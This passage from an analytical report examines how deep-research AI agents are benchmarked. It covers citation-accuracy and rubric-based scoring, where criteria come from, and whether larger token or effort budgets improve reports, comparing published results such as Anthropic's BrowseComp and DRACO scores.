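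FACT produces two figures, citation accuracy and the number of effective citations. Citation accuracy is the share of these statements that the cited pages support, calculated for each report and then averaged over all tasks. A report without citations gets an accuracy of zero. The number of effective citations is the average number of supported statements per report.

If the pages support 11 of 12 cited statements in the short report and 45 of 60 in the long one, the short report has higher accuracy (92% against 75%), but the long report has about four times as many effective citations. The false running time could be among the long report's 15 unsupported statements, where it would count the same as a wrong founding date for one of the suppliers.

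Du and colleagues' results for real systems show a similar split:

| System in spring 2025 | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Gemini's reports had more than eleven times as many effective citations as Claude's, but they also had roughly 25 unsupported citations per report, compared with fewer than one in Claude's. Neither figure alone is enough to decide which report to trust. An agent that reads more pages can add supported statements almost indefinitely, whether or not they help answer the request.

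FACT also doesn't check statements without citations, so a report with one well-supported fact and forty uncited guesses could have perfect citation accuracy. A cited page can also support a false statement, for example if a supplier's brochure exaggerates battery life. The *DEER* benchmark addresses the first problem by checking claims across the whole report. Checking against other sources would help with the second, but often can't settle whether a statement is true. In *DeepResearchEval*, statements that the checker could neither confirm nor refute were much more common than wrong ones.

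### Where the criteria come from

A rubric's fairness depends heavily on who or what supplied its criteria. *DRACO* used 26 experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. An expert usually needed 45 to 60 minutes and at least six exchanges with a model to draft one rubric, which a second expert then reviewed.

Next, Zhong and colleagues ran Perplexity's own research agent on the task. If it scored above 90%, they judged the task too easy or the rubric too lenient and sent the task back to the first expert. About 45% of tasks went back at this stage. The revisions left room for later agents to improve, but they also made one company's agent the standard for difficulty.

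The requests and about 2,500 criteria in *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of human work. The rubrics include requirements that a user would expect but might not state. The agents lost most of their marks by missing such context or by reasoning poorly about what they had found. A simple checklist based on the wording of the request could easily have missed those weaknesses.

Models can write criteria much more cheaply than people can, as the grader does in RACE. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used human preferences to train a model to write criteria for each request, then used those criteria to train a research agent. The agent scored higher on DeepResearch Bench than versions trained with GPT-5's criteria or with general criteria written by people. But the benchmark's criteria also come from a model, so the higher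 score doesn't show that human readers would prefer the agent's reports.

Huang and colleagues tie model-written criteria to source text. They start from a Wikipedia article and follow its links for up to three steps, using Claude Opus 4.8 to select which links to keep. The model then writes a research request and, for each link, one criterion that is met if the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. The benchmark has 144 requests with an average of 306 criteria each, far more than experts could write by hand.

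Even if a grader judges every criterion correctly, counting the criteria a report meets can give a poor picture of the whole report. A report that briefly mentions every major branch of a subject could meet as many criteria as one that follows a few branches in detail. Huang and colleagues therefore use the positions of the criteria in the network of links to calculate separate scores for breadth and depth, then combine them by taking the square root of their product. Three experts rated 72 reports, and the average rank correlation with their overall ratings was 0.83 for the combined score and 0.60 for a simple count of met criteria.

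The choice of model used to write the tasks also affects the scores. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten tasks with another model, Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 5's average score fell from 56.8% to 40.2%. Claude still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The original tasks may have favoured Claude because a model from the same family wrote them, but ten tasks are too few to rule out other explanations.

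Existing expert reports are a third source of criteria. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from 132 expert-written articles, one for each task. A model extracted the criteria and people revised them, with more than 400 hours of expert review. Each task averages about 71 criteria. According to the project page, a criterion contains the answer, such as a figure and an acceptable margin of error, so the grader doesn't need to know the subject.

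Agents may not consult the source article, and the grader gives a separate verdict of −1 if a report relies on a blocked source. In January 2026, the best agents met fewer than half of the criteria. The highest score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which covers 130 tasks, is now 56.1%. An agent can lose points for poor research or for choosing different evidence than the article's author did.

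In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much expert reports differ in what they cover. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports and sorted them into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers. For each type they identified questions that several reports address, such as which capabilities give a company an advantage over its competitors and whether that advantage can last. The median expert report covered only 54% of the questions for its type.

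Wang and colleagues then scored ten agents again, using only the questions that appeared in the report behind each task. The agents' scores rose by 10.5 points on average, and their ranking changed considerably. About half of the rise occurred because a single report has a larger share of common questions, which agents answer better. Three reports covered 79% of the questions, and ten covered 96%. Because they removed questions from a finished rubric and didn't write new rubrics from single reports, their results give only an indirect estimate of the problem for DeepResearch Bench II.

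Their completeness score also doesn't measure correctness. A report gets credit for comparing a company with named competitors on the same measure even if the numbers are wrong. Wang and colleagues tested separate checks of facts and reasoning, but left the results out of the score because two model graders disagreed too often.

### Important findings that no criterion mentions

All these sources of criteria have trouble with unexpected findings. Under DRACO's method, the notice about the closed repair workshop in Abidjan could even lose the report points if the rubric's author believed the workshop was still open and wrote a criterion that requires the report to recommend it.

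RACE is more flexible, because the grader could give a higher mark for insight. But the grader writes its criteria before reading the report, and it has to recognise for itself why the closure matters. FACT would count the notice as one effective citation, equal to any other.

Designers have tried several ways around the problem. For open-ended tasks such as recommendations, *LifeSearch* scores a report on how deeply it compares the options and whether its choice fits the user's constraints. A report can then earn full credit for recommending a product that the rubric's author had never heard of. This helps when a report answers the question in an unexpected way, but less when it warns about something the user didn't ask about.

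General criteria can cover any subject. *Dr. Bench* (2025) applies the same list to every report and gives two points for proposing innovative ideas or directions for future research. The closed workshop might not qualify, since it is a fact, not an idea. A trivial suggestion would earn the same two points as one that changed the reader's decision.

Combining many expert reports fills gaps that any one author leaves, but it favours common questions. Wang and colleagues drop a question if fewer than three reports address it, unless it has distinct analytical value, and they caution that a question's frequency doesn't measure its importance. They also describe FinResearchBench II, another benchmark, which draws its criteria from several agents' reports on the same request. A new finding could enter such a rubric after one agent reports it. Someone would still have to establish that the finding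 was true and important, and rescore earlier reports to allow a fair comparison.

Unexpected findings may matter more as compute budgets grow. The expert who drafts a DRACO rubric in under an hour will probably list the facts that a competent search finds early. An agent that reads millions of tokens may go well beyond that list, and it is likely to get less credit for each new finding as it does.

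## Report-writing agents given larger budgets

The simplest way to test whether more compute improves reports is to give one agent a larger budget, change nothing else and score the new reports. Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of compute. In *LifeSearch*, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 86 steps per task and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 took 11 steps and scored 37.1%, but the two models also differ in how well they reason and write.

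Several research groups have given report-writing agents larger budgets and measured the effect on report scores. Scores rose in every experiment, at least at first. In most experiments the gains then shrank, though at very different budget sizes, and one system from 2025 was still improving at its largest budget.

### From three rounds of research to ten

*FS-Researcher* divides the work between two agents that share a folder. The first, the Context Builder, breaks the request into topics in an index file, searches the web, saves the pages it uses and writes notes that cite the saved copies. Because it keeps this material in files, the agent can collect far more than its context window holds and open only what it needs.

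The Context Builder works in rounds. At the start of each round, it reviews the folder and plans what to do next. At the end, it uses a checklist to look for problems, such as an important point that relies on only one or two weak sources, and records the gaps for the next round. It stops when it finds no more problems or reaches its limit on rounds.

The second agent, the Report Writer, has no web access. It drafts an outline from the notes, then writes one section per session, checking each section as it goes and the whole report at the end. It can use as many sessions as it needs, so the experiment varied the amount of writing only indirectly, by varying the research budget.

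The researchers tested limits of 3, 5 and 10 rounds on ten requests from DeepResearch Bench, using GPT-5. The table shows averages per report, with RACE scores in the last five rows.

| | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 28.6 | 38.4 | 66.3 |
| Page reads | 32.4 | 45.3 | 58.0 |
| Saved sources | 21.6 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| Report length (characters) | 21,300 | 25,100 | 29,200 |
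| Citations | 18.5 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
| Cost | $6.10 | $8.16 | $12.54 |
| Comprehensiveness | 49.72 | 51.96 | 52.31 |
| Insight | 52.27 | 53.43 | 54.70 |
| Instruction following | 51.41 | 51.73 | 52.67 |
| Readability | 51.43 | 51.93 | 51.66 |
| Overall | 51.18 | 52.37 | 53.05 |

The overall score rose by 1.87 points while the cost doubled. The gain per doubling of cost was about 2.8 points between three and five rounds and 1.1 points between five and ten.

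Comprehensiveness gained 2.24 points from the first budget increase and only 0.35 from the second. Insight kept rising at about the same pace, and instruction following gained more from the second increase than from the first. Readability hardly changed. The later rounds therefore seem to have improved the analysis more than the coverage.

The overall gain is larger than it looks, because RACE compresses the differences between reports. A score of 51.18 means the report's mark was about 5% higher than the reference's, and 53.05 means about 13% higher. If the reference got 7.65 out of 10, as in the cold-chain example, the report's mark would have risen from about 8.0 to 8.6.

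However, ten requests are a small sample. With three rounds, the same agent scored 52.76 on the full benchmark of 100 tasks, 1.58 points more than on these ten. The choice of requests can therefore shift the score almost as much as seven extra rounds do. Using the same ten requests for every budget makes the comparison fairer, but differences of a few tenths of a point, like those in readability, could easily be due to chance.

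A score doesn't show how additional rounds change a report's recommendations. One of the ten requests asked for a comparison of the world's ten strongest insurance companies and a choice of the two or three most likely to have the largest total assets in future. The agent chose Allianz, China Life and Ping An after five rounds, and AIA, Allianz and Manulife after ten. By the tenth round it had saved about as many sources (59 instead of 55) but written more notes (98 instead of 75). Two of the three recommendations changed, and nobody can check yet which list is better.

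On this request, readability fell from 59.3 with three rounds to 54.8 with ten, as the reports filled up with solvency ratios and citations. Fixing this takes fairly little extra compute. When the researchers added a final pass that rewrote the ten-round reports in plainer language, average readability recovered to 51.92 and the overall score did not fall.

More rounds didn't make up for a weaker model. GPT-5-mini scored 46.63 with ten rounds, well below GPT-5's score with three, although its reports cost only $2.51 each.

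### Searching from a draft

In *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier Google system on both reports and short answers. It starts with a research plan and a rough draft, which the model writes mostly from what it learned in training. The agent then finds a gap in the draft, writes a search question about it, condenses the search results into an answer and revises the draft. It repeats this up to 20 times before writing the final report. In the cold-chain report, the agent might first guess how long a refrigeration unit runs without power, then search for the real figure. The word "diffusion" comes from image generators that start with random noise and remove it step by step.

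The system also uses parallel scaling. It writes five versions of each search question and three versions of each answer, and merges the answers into one. For reports, a grader model criticises the text once and the agent revises it.

Han and colleagues added these methods in two stages to a basic agent that does all its research before it writes. The table shows accuracy for short answers and, for reports, how often a grader preferred the agent's report to one from OpenAI Deep Research on the same request. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and HLE-Search is a sample of 200 HLE questions that require a web search. GAIA contains practical questions for AI assistants.

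| Benchmark | Basic agent | With parallel versions and criticism | With draft-guided search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongForm Research (reports) | 39.4% | 60.9% | 69.1% |
| DeepConsult (reports) | 24.5% | 59.8% | 74.5% |
| HLE-Search (short answers) | 26.8% | 30.6% | 33.9% |
| HLE (short answers) | 28.6% | 29.4% | 34.3% |
| GAIA (short answers) | 61.8% | 63.0% | 69.1% |

Report win rates rose by 30 and 50 points, while short-answer accuracy rose by 6 to 7. The larger gain doesn't necessarily mean that compute helps reports more, because a win rate measures how often a report is better, not how much better it is. If two systems write reports of similar quality, a small improvement to every report can turn many narrow losses into wins.

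Some of the gain may also come from tailoring reports to the grading criteria. The model that critiques the reports judges them on qualities such as helpfulness and comprehensiveness, the same two criteria used in the final comparison. The final grader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human raters in 60.8% of comparisons, while two human raters agreed with each other in 69.0%.

Each stage in the table changes the method as well as the amount of compute. For a cleaner test, Han and colleagues kept the full system fixed, increased the number of search-and-revision steps to 20, and plotted the win rate on LongForm Research against the time taken. They describe the gains as growing, with no sign of an early plateau. On HLE-Search, the same agent matched or beat competing systems that took a similar amount of time.

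After nine steps, 45% of the total, the draft contained 51.2% of the information in the final report. Information therefore entered the report at a nearly even pace, which fits the absence of a plateau. The basic agent also lost most of its comparisons with OpenAI's system, so it had more room to improve than a stronger agent would have had.

How the agent chose its searches mattered, as well as how many it made. With nine steps of draft-guided search, its win rate was 4.2 points higher than with 20 searches made without a draft. The draft-guided searches also covered more new material.

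### Where the gains level off

Two experiments from 2026 did find a plateau, both with small models of about 8 billion parameters. The agent in *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) writes a short draft, picks the section that most needs more depth, splits it into subsections, and then researches and writes those. The agent normally decides when to stop. To measure the effect of this deepening, *AgentCPM-Report* instead fixed the number of steps, from 0 to 15, on DeepResearch Bench.

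Scores rose steadily, then levelled off at about nine steps. Comprehensiveness and insight each gained nearly 6 points, more than twice their gains in the test with three to ten rounds. But this experiment started from a bare draft, while the Context Builder had already done three rounds of research at its lowest setting.

The plateau may partly reflect the library the agent searched, a fixed collection of 2.86 million documents, about 95% of them abstracts of scientific papers. The agent also could not divide a report into more than three levels of headings. Once it had found the useful abstracts and split the main sections, further steps added little. The agent might keep improving for longer if it could search the open web.

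The developers also had trouble teaching the agent when to stop. The larger model that produced its training examples tended either to continue indefinitely or to stop at an arbitrary point, so they made it continue for too long, scored each draft and cut the example off at the best one. An agent trained on these shortened examples scored 46.73, compared with 45.80 for one trained on the originals. An operator who always keeps the last draft may be using extra compute to get a worse report.

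*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the second plateau. The researchers tested two versions of an agent on 128 research questions, with budgets of between 2 and 14 turns. In one turn, the agent could run up to two searches or open up to two pages. The researchers trained the first version only on the quality of its final reports, and also rewarded the second for each turn that found new support for one of the rubric's criteria.

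The first version did best with 12 turns, scoring 66.41, while the second reached 67.69 with eight turns. Both started from the same model, so the number of turns an agent needs depends on how well it has learned to search.

The agents' context window may also have limited the benefit of longer runs. It held 32,768 tokens, which eight tool responses of the maximum length would have filled. The report had to fit in the remaining space, so an agent that read more could have less room to write. Storing research in files, as the Context Builder does, largely avoids this problem.

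*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that different qualities can level off at different times. The paper's agent revises an outline after each round of research, and the outlines were scored over five rounds. Breadth approached 99 out of 100 by the fifth round, while the score for supporting evidence had reached only the mid-60s by the third or fourth. When the agent could choose when to stop, it stopped after 3.2 rounds on average but used all five on 19% of tasks. These scores are for outlines, and a better outline doesn't guarantee a better report.

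The numbers of steps in these studies aren't comparable. Eight turns in Zhu and colleagues' test allow at most 16 searches, while ten rounds of the Context Builder included 66. Zhu and colleagues' agents also had a context window about one thirtieth the size of the smallest token budget that Anthropic tested on BrowseComp. An 8-billion-parameter model leveling off after eight turns is therefore weak evidence of where a current frontier model with a million tokens would level off.

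### New sources, repeated sources and longer text

In *FS-Researcher*, new sources became more expensive to find as the number of rounds grew. Going from three rounds to five added 10 searches, 13 page reads and almost 12 saved sources. Going from five to ten added 28 searches and another 13 page reads, but only 5.5 saved sources. Dividing the whole increase in cost by the number of added sources gives about 18 cents per source for the first step and 80 cents for the second.

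With a larger budget, the report writer also used a larger share of its saved sources. Between five and ten rounds, citations rose by about 10, nearly twice the increase in saved sources. With ten rounds, the reports cited almost as many sources as the agent had saved.

Returns diminish partly because a source provides less new information the more an agent uses it. *Baikal* (Agarwal, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents make this worse when they base each search on what they have just read. In the cold-chain task, an agent that finds a detailed Thermo King brochure may keep searching for Thermo King and run out of budget before it reaches the off-grid suppliers.

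Their alternative is to group the available documents by topic and decide explicitly which group to investigate next. With the same budget of 50 subquestions, their best version scored 28% and 36% higher than the strongest competing agents on two large collections of tables and text. Choosing the next group at random was among the best strategies, which suggests that spreading the searches out mattered more than choosing cleverly. The result partly reflects the scoring, which rewards findings that differ from earlier ones, and each collection had only 15 requests.

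Adding more agents doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Argus* (2026) points out that the gain from parallel research is limited if several agents retrieve the same evidence.

Zhu and colleagues measured this kind of repetition within single runs. A model rated how much each page helped to satisfy each criterion, first considering the page alone and then with a list of what earlier pages had established. The analysis included only criteria for which the agent already had some evidence. Once the model took the earlier evidence into account, 20.9% of the highest ratings fell to zero for the version of the agent trained only on final reports, compared with 12.0% for the version rewarded for new evidence.

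More evidence didn't always lead to a better report, either. By 12 turns, the first version had collected slightly more useful evidence than the second, according to the same kind of judgments, but its reports scored lower at every budget the researchers tested.

*Not Worth Another Token* (Kolukuluru, Ashok and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an agent's research could be removed. It used GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that divides a request into subquestions, which can lead to further subquestions. Just before writing the report, the unmodified agent discarded a third of the material it had already found and processed.

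In one test, a filter applied after each search kept only results that were relevant to the request and sufficiently different from what the agent already had. Results the filter removed couldn't lead to new subquestions. In another test, a language model decided what to keep. The scores are averages over 100 requests.

| | Full research | Filter for relevance and novelty | Language model as filter |
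|---|---|---|---|
| Subquestions explored | 29.0 | 8.8 | 14.9 |
| Tokens | 375,000 | 115,000 | 212,000 |
| Report quality, according to a grader | 57.83 | 56.62 | 59.65 |
| Coverage of key points, less contradictions | 70.23 | 63.49 | 49.65 |

Full research used more than three times as many tokens as the relevance filter. It scored 1.2 points higher on quality and 6.7 points higher on key points, or about 0.7 and 3.9 points per doubling of tokens. An operator who looked only at the quality score would probably conclude that most of the research was wasted, but the gain in key points is a much stronger reason to do it.

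The disagreement is even clearer with the language-model filter. The grader preferred reports written with this filter to those based on full research, although the filtered reports scored over 20 points lower on key points. Kolukuluru and colleagues caution that they didn't test an agent that searched less from the start. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of choosing better material from that of a smaller budget.

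An agent may also read more without adding much to its report. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4.1 visited 25% more pages when it revised its reports without outside feedback, but its citations rose by only 4%. The study concludes that more research activity does not reliably raise scores unless the agent also gets specific guidance.

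Some of the budget goes into longer text. Between three and ten rounds, the reports in *FS-Researcher* grew by 37% and their citations doubled, so they also contained more evidence per page. Across the agents in *LifeSearch*, longer reports tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60. But Hy4 Preview scored 49.7% with just under 10,000 characters per report, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored 43.1% with about 12,100. Graders may also reward length for its own sake, which would exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget.

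An agent may not need to keep the full text of everything it reads. When the researchers had GPT-5-mini summarise web pages for the Context Builder, the cost of the research stage fell by 47% and the overall score barely changed, from 51.18 to 51.14. This is some evidence against the concern that condensing material harms reports more than it harms code. But RACE could easily miss a wrong figure or a lost qualification.

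How the agent writes can matter more than additional research. When the Report Writer used the same notes but wrote the whole report in one pass instead of section by section, its score fell from 52.76 to 47.63. This 5.1-point loss is almost three times the gain from raising the research limit from three rounds to ten. Insight fell the most, by 8.8 points.

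## The same models on short answers and on reports

The experiments with larger report budgets used different agents, search tools and scoring methods, so their results are hard to compare with the gains on BrowseComp. Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models, allow a closer comparison. In several 2026 cards, Anthropic tested the same model on BrowseComp and DRACO with almost the same tools.

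Two models have published scores on both benchmarks, and the stronger one did better on each. But Anthropic allowed up to ten times as many tokens for a BrowseComp question as for a DRACO report, so its results don't show whether reports would keep improving with larger token budgets.

### Scores on both benchmarks

On both benchmarks, the model can search the web, fetch pages and run code. It can also call the search tool from inside a program, for example to run twenty searches at once and keep only the relevant lines. For the Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 scores below, Anthropic set reasoning effort to max, the highest level, and used adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusts how long it reasons at each step.

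| Model | Date of card | BrowseComp, up to 10M tokens | DRACO, up to about 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 84.3% | 80.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | about 90.5% | Plotted against cost |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | — | Plotted against cost |

Anthropic reported BrowseComp and DRACO scores for Opus 4.8 and, two weeks later, for Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 scored 3.7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on BrowseComp and 6.0 points higher on DRACO. Opus 4.8 had less room to improve on BrowseComp, so it also helps to compare how far each model fell short of a full score. Mythos 5 missed about a quarter fewer BrowseComp questions (12.0% instead of 15.7%) and lost 31% fewer DRACO points (13.6 instead of 19.6).

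HLE, a set of very hard academic questions, also has short answers, and Anthropic capped it at 1M tokens, similar to DRACO's cap. With tools, Opus 4.8 scored 57.9%, and R&D World lists 64.5% for Mythos 5. The gain of 6.6 points is slightly larger than on DRACO, but it removes only 16% of the errors. Whether reports improved more than short answers therefore depends on the benchmark and on whether improvement is measured in points or in the share of errors removed.

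These differences are between models, so they don't measure the effect of compute. But they show that a DRACO score can rise well above 80% with Anthropic's grader, so if Opus 4.8's score stopped rising near 80% as effort increased, a limit in the scoring method would be an unlikely explanation.

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the standard error on each score is about one point. DRACO has only 100 tasks, and Anthropic had Opus 4.8 write one report for each, then graded each report five times and averaged the results. Averaging evens out the grader's inconsistency, but it doesn't measure how much the score would change if the model wrote the reports again. If the scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error on a model's average would be 1.5 points. Using the same tasks for every model reduces the uncertainty in a comparison, and a six-point difference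 would probably be real. A one-point difference between neighbouring effort levels could easily be chance.

DRACO scores also depend heavily on the grader. Zhong and colleagues mainly graded with Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 instead. Anthropic warns that changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how the systems rank. Opus 4.8's 80.4% is therefore not comparable with the 70.5% that Perplexity's agent scored with Gemini as the grader.

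This makes it harder to find matching pairs from other developers. R&D World gives a BrowseComp score of 84.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, taken from OpenAI's launch material. That is about one question more than Opus 4.8 answered correctly. But the original DRACO tests used OpenAI's older o3 research agent, which scored 52.1%, so the two scores come from different models. Perplexity's agent ran on Claude models, but pairing its DRACO score with Claude's BrowseComp accuracy would mix two different agents. Anthropic's pairs have their own faults, but each pair uses the same model and nearly the same tools on both tests.

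The 90.5% for Opus 5 is the single-agent score implied by the ten-agent team's result, which came from a pre-release configuration. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 90.8% for the model on "agentic search", which is probably also a BrowseComp score.

Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had already reached 87.9% on BrowseComp, almost the same as Mythos 5. But according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 achieves comparable accuracy at a lower cost per task. The top scores don't show this improvement, but an operator with a fixed budget would benefit from it.

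### Ten times as many tokens for short answers

Subtracting a model's DRACO score from its BrowseComp score would be a mistake even if the scales had the same units, because only the BrowseComp score includes any gain the model made between 1M and 10M tokens.

Anthropic's DRACO charts don't show whether report scores keep rising beyond about 1M tokens, because Anthropic never gave the models more than that. The charts would look the same whether scores stopped rising at 1M or rose by three points with every further doubling, which would put an 8M-token run nine points above a 1M-token run.

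The same limit affects Anthropic's comment about context compaction. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on DRACO, it capped each run at 1M total tokens and triggered compaction whenever the context reached 200,000 tokens, so a full-length run would fill the context about five times. For Mythos 5, Anthropic turned compaction off because it "does not significantly help for this task", so the model could keep everything it had read, up to 980,000 tokens.

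Compaction lets a run continue past the limit of the context window. It also keeps the context short, which may make it easier for a model to use what is there. On DRACO, only the second benefit was possible, because the total stayed at or below 1M tokens with or without compaction. Anthropic's comment therefore suggests that an agent writes about equally good reports from summaries and from its full notes. The comment is not evidence about whether another nine million tokens of research would improve the reports.

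The comment also slightly eases the concern that summaries drop exact figures and qualifications, because Anthropic would probably have called compaction harmful instead of unhelpful if it had badly damaged the reports. But the comment doesn't include the two scores, and a run that fills its context five times is a much easier test than a 10M-token run, which might fill it fifty times.

The DRACO limit may also be low enough to cut some research short. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 with web search used an average of about 700,000 tokens per task, so its longest runs probably used considerably more. Anthropic uses different tools and doesn't report how many of its runs approach 980,000 tokens. If many do at max effort, the limit could flatten the end of the effort curve, because the model would have to stop searching and write its report early.

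A higher limit might make a difference only on the hardest tasks, as with Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. The cold-chain report, with its four cities and several suppliers, seems more likely to be one of these tasks than a request to identify one designer.

A direct test would be to have the model write the DRACO reports at max effort with limits of 1M, 2M, 5M and 10M tokens. At the $84 per run estimated earlier from Fable 5.2's prices, 100 reports using 10M tokens each would cost about $8,400, excluding grading and any discount for text the model has already processed.

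### Varying the effort and varying the limit

Anthropic published several curves for Opus 5 that relate scores to compute, including these four:

| Benchmark | What Anthropic varied | Token limit |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Token limit | 1M to 10M |
| BrowseComp | Reasoning effort, from low to max | 10M |
| HLE with tools | Reasoning effort, from low to max | 1M |
| DRACO | Reasoning effort, from low to max | 980,000 |

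Raising the limit mainly affects runs that would have reached the old one, usually on hard questions. Raising the effort can change any run, so an effort curve can rise even if no run comes close to the limit.

The BrowseComp and DRACO effort curves look like a natural pair, but the tenfold difference in limits remains.

HLE is a closer match in this respect, as is DeepSearchQA, which asks for complete lists and has the same limit as DRACO. But HLE tests search much less than BrowseComp does. Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% on it without tools, so searching and running code added only 8.1 points. If more effort raised HLE scores faster than DRACO scores, this might be because reasoning benefits more from effort than searching does, rather than because short answers benefit more than reports.

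The BrowseComp and DRACO conditions nearly match at one point for the older models. Anthropic ran these models at max effort throughout the chart that varies the BrowseComp limit. Their results at 1M tokens therefore have the same effort setting as the last point on each model's DRACO curve, and almost the same limit. Comparing those two points is fairer than comparing the headline scores, although one pair per model isn't enough to calculate a rate of improvement. Opus 5 can't be compared this way because Anthropic used an unreleased effort setting for its BrowseComp results in that chart.

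Anthropic plots these curves against the average cost per task. As a measure of compute, cost has an advantage over the token limit because it reflects what the model used, not just what it was allowed to use. But cost and tokens don't rise at the same rate, because an agent sends its earlier work back to the model at each step, and Anthropic charges much less for text the model has recently processed. In its cost figures for a coding benchmark, Anthropic counted this text at a tenth of the normal input price. At Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, rereading a million tokens would cost 80 cents.

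When cost doubles, the number of tokens read may therefore more than double. Anyone who treats the two as equal could overestimate how much a model gains from each doubling of tokens. Anthropic also had to estimate the savings from rereading for some of the older models, so their curves' positions on the cost axis are approximate.

Anthropic reports that BrowseComp accuracy generally rises with the number of tokens allowed, that Opus 4.8 made better use of larger limits than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and that Opus 5 beat all other Claude models at any given price. In its comment on the DRACO effort curves for Opus 4.8, Anthropic says only that the model improved on Opus 4.7 at max effort. It does not say whether Opus 4.8 was also better at lower effort, or how much each step up in effort added to the score.

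### Opus 4.7 and the changed BrowseComp test

In Anthropic's April 2026 results, Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp but higher on DRACO. If the pattern is real, a model can get worse at finding obscure facts while getting better at writing reports. Predicting report quality from BrowseComp accuracy would then be risky, even for models from the same family.

A month later, Anthropic changed its BrowseComp test and ran the earlier models again. It improved its list of blocked web pages to keep leaked answers out of the results. It also made every result use adaptive thinking and compaction at 200,000 tokens. These last two changes imply that the older results had not all used the same settings, so the April comparison may reflect differences in settings as well as differences between the models. Anthropic says the new scores for past models differ from those in earlier cards.

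Leaked answers probably account for little of the April result. When Anthropic rechecked Opus 4.6 for leaks in March, the model's multi-agent score fell by only a quarter of a point. The effects of compaction and the thinking mode are harder to estimate. One model may lose track of its search after a summary while another doesn't, so using the same settings for both could narrow or widen the gap.

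Anthropic plotted the new results for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but in its commentary it compares both models with Opus 4.8, not with each other. The commentary doesn't establish whether Opus 4.7 still trails Opus 4.6. The DRACO half of the reversal is also uncertain, because a small difference on 100 tasks could be due to chance.

Even if the reversal held up, the unequal token limits could explain it without any conflict between the two skills. A high BrowseComp score requires some runs to keep making progress over millions of tokens and dozens of summaries, while DRACO covers only the first million tokens. A model that researches slightly better than its predecessor but stops making progress in very long runs would score lower on BrowseComp and higher on DRACO.

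Comparing the two models at different token limits could test this explanation. If Opus 4.7 matched Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp at 1M tokens and fell behind only at higher limits, its weakness would be in very long runs, and longer research might also fail to improve its reports. If Opus 4.7 already trailed at 1M tokens, finding facts and writing reports would seem to depend on partly different abilities. Without that comparison, the April results are weak evidence for either view.

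### Effort and other professional work

Anthropic also reports how effort affects scores on other open-ended work. For Fable 5.1, two of the benchmarks come from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA v2 has 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, in which the model produces documents, slides, diagrams or spreadsheets. Graders compare the work of two models without knowing which model produced which. AA-Briefcase has longer projects with thousands of source files, and a panel of models grades the work with rubrics and direct comparisons.

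Both benchmarks convert the results into Elo ratings, which chess organisations also use. Under the standard formula, a lead of 75 points means that the higher-rated side should win about 61% of comparisons, and a lead of 8 points means about 51%. Anthropic gives these ratings for Fable 5.1, where "xhigh" is the level just below max:

| Reasoning effort | GDPval-AA v2 | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|
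| High | — | 1611 |
| Xhigh | 1835 | 1686 |
| Max | 1853 | 1694 |

On AA-Briefcase, the model gained 75 points between high and xhigh effort but only 8 between xhigh and max. On GDPval-AA v2, it gained 18 points between xhigh and max. Both gains from xhigh to max are within the margin of error. Compared with max, xhigh used about 25% fewer output tokens on GDPval-AA v2 and 19% fewer on AA-Briefcase.

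This resembles AISI's finding that HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual token budget, though this test is closer to report writing because the models produce finished documents and can use tools. But the last step increased output tokens by only about a quarter to a third, which would probably add little even if scores were still rising steadily with each doubling. On AA-Briefcase, the score clearly improved between high and xhigh, and the model also used noticeably more tokens.

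Comparisons of the newest models suggest that a model can be stronger on difficult technical tasks without producing better finished documents. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for long, complex and difficult work. Yet Opus 5.5 still rates higher on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two benchmarks on which, as Mowshowitz points out, a judge evaluates the finished work. Mowshowitz also prefers Opus 5.5 for editing. The graders may be missing some of Fable 5.2's strengths, or its additional ability may matter less for this kind of work. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

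More effort can also lower a score. FrontierCode is a set of 150 programming tasks from the company Cognition, scored with tests of whether the code works and weighted criteria for its quality. On the extended version, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, with 63.6%, and scored lower at high effort and above. The older Fable 5 kept improving as effort increased and reached 64.9% at xhigh.

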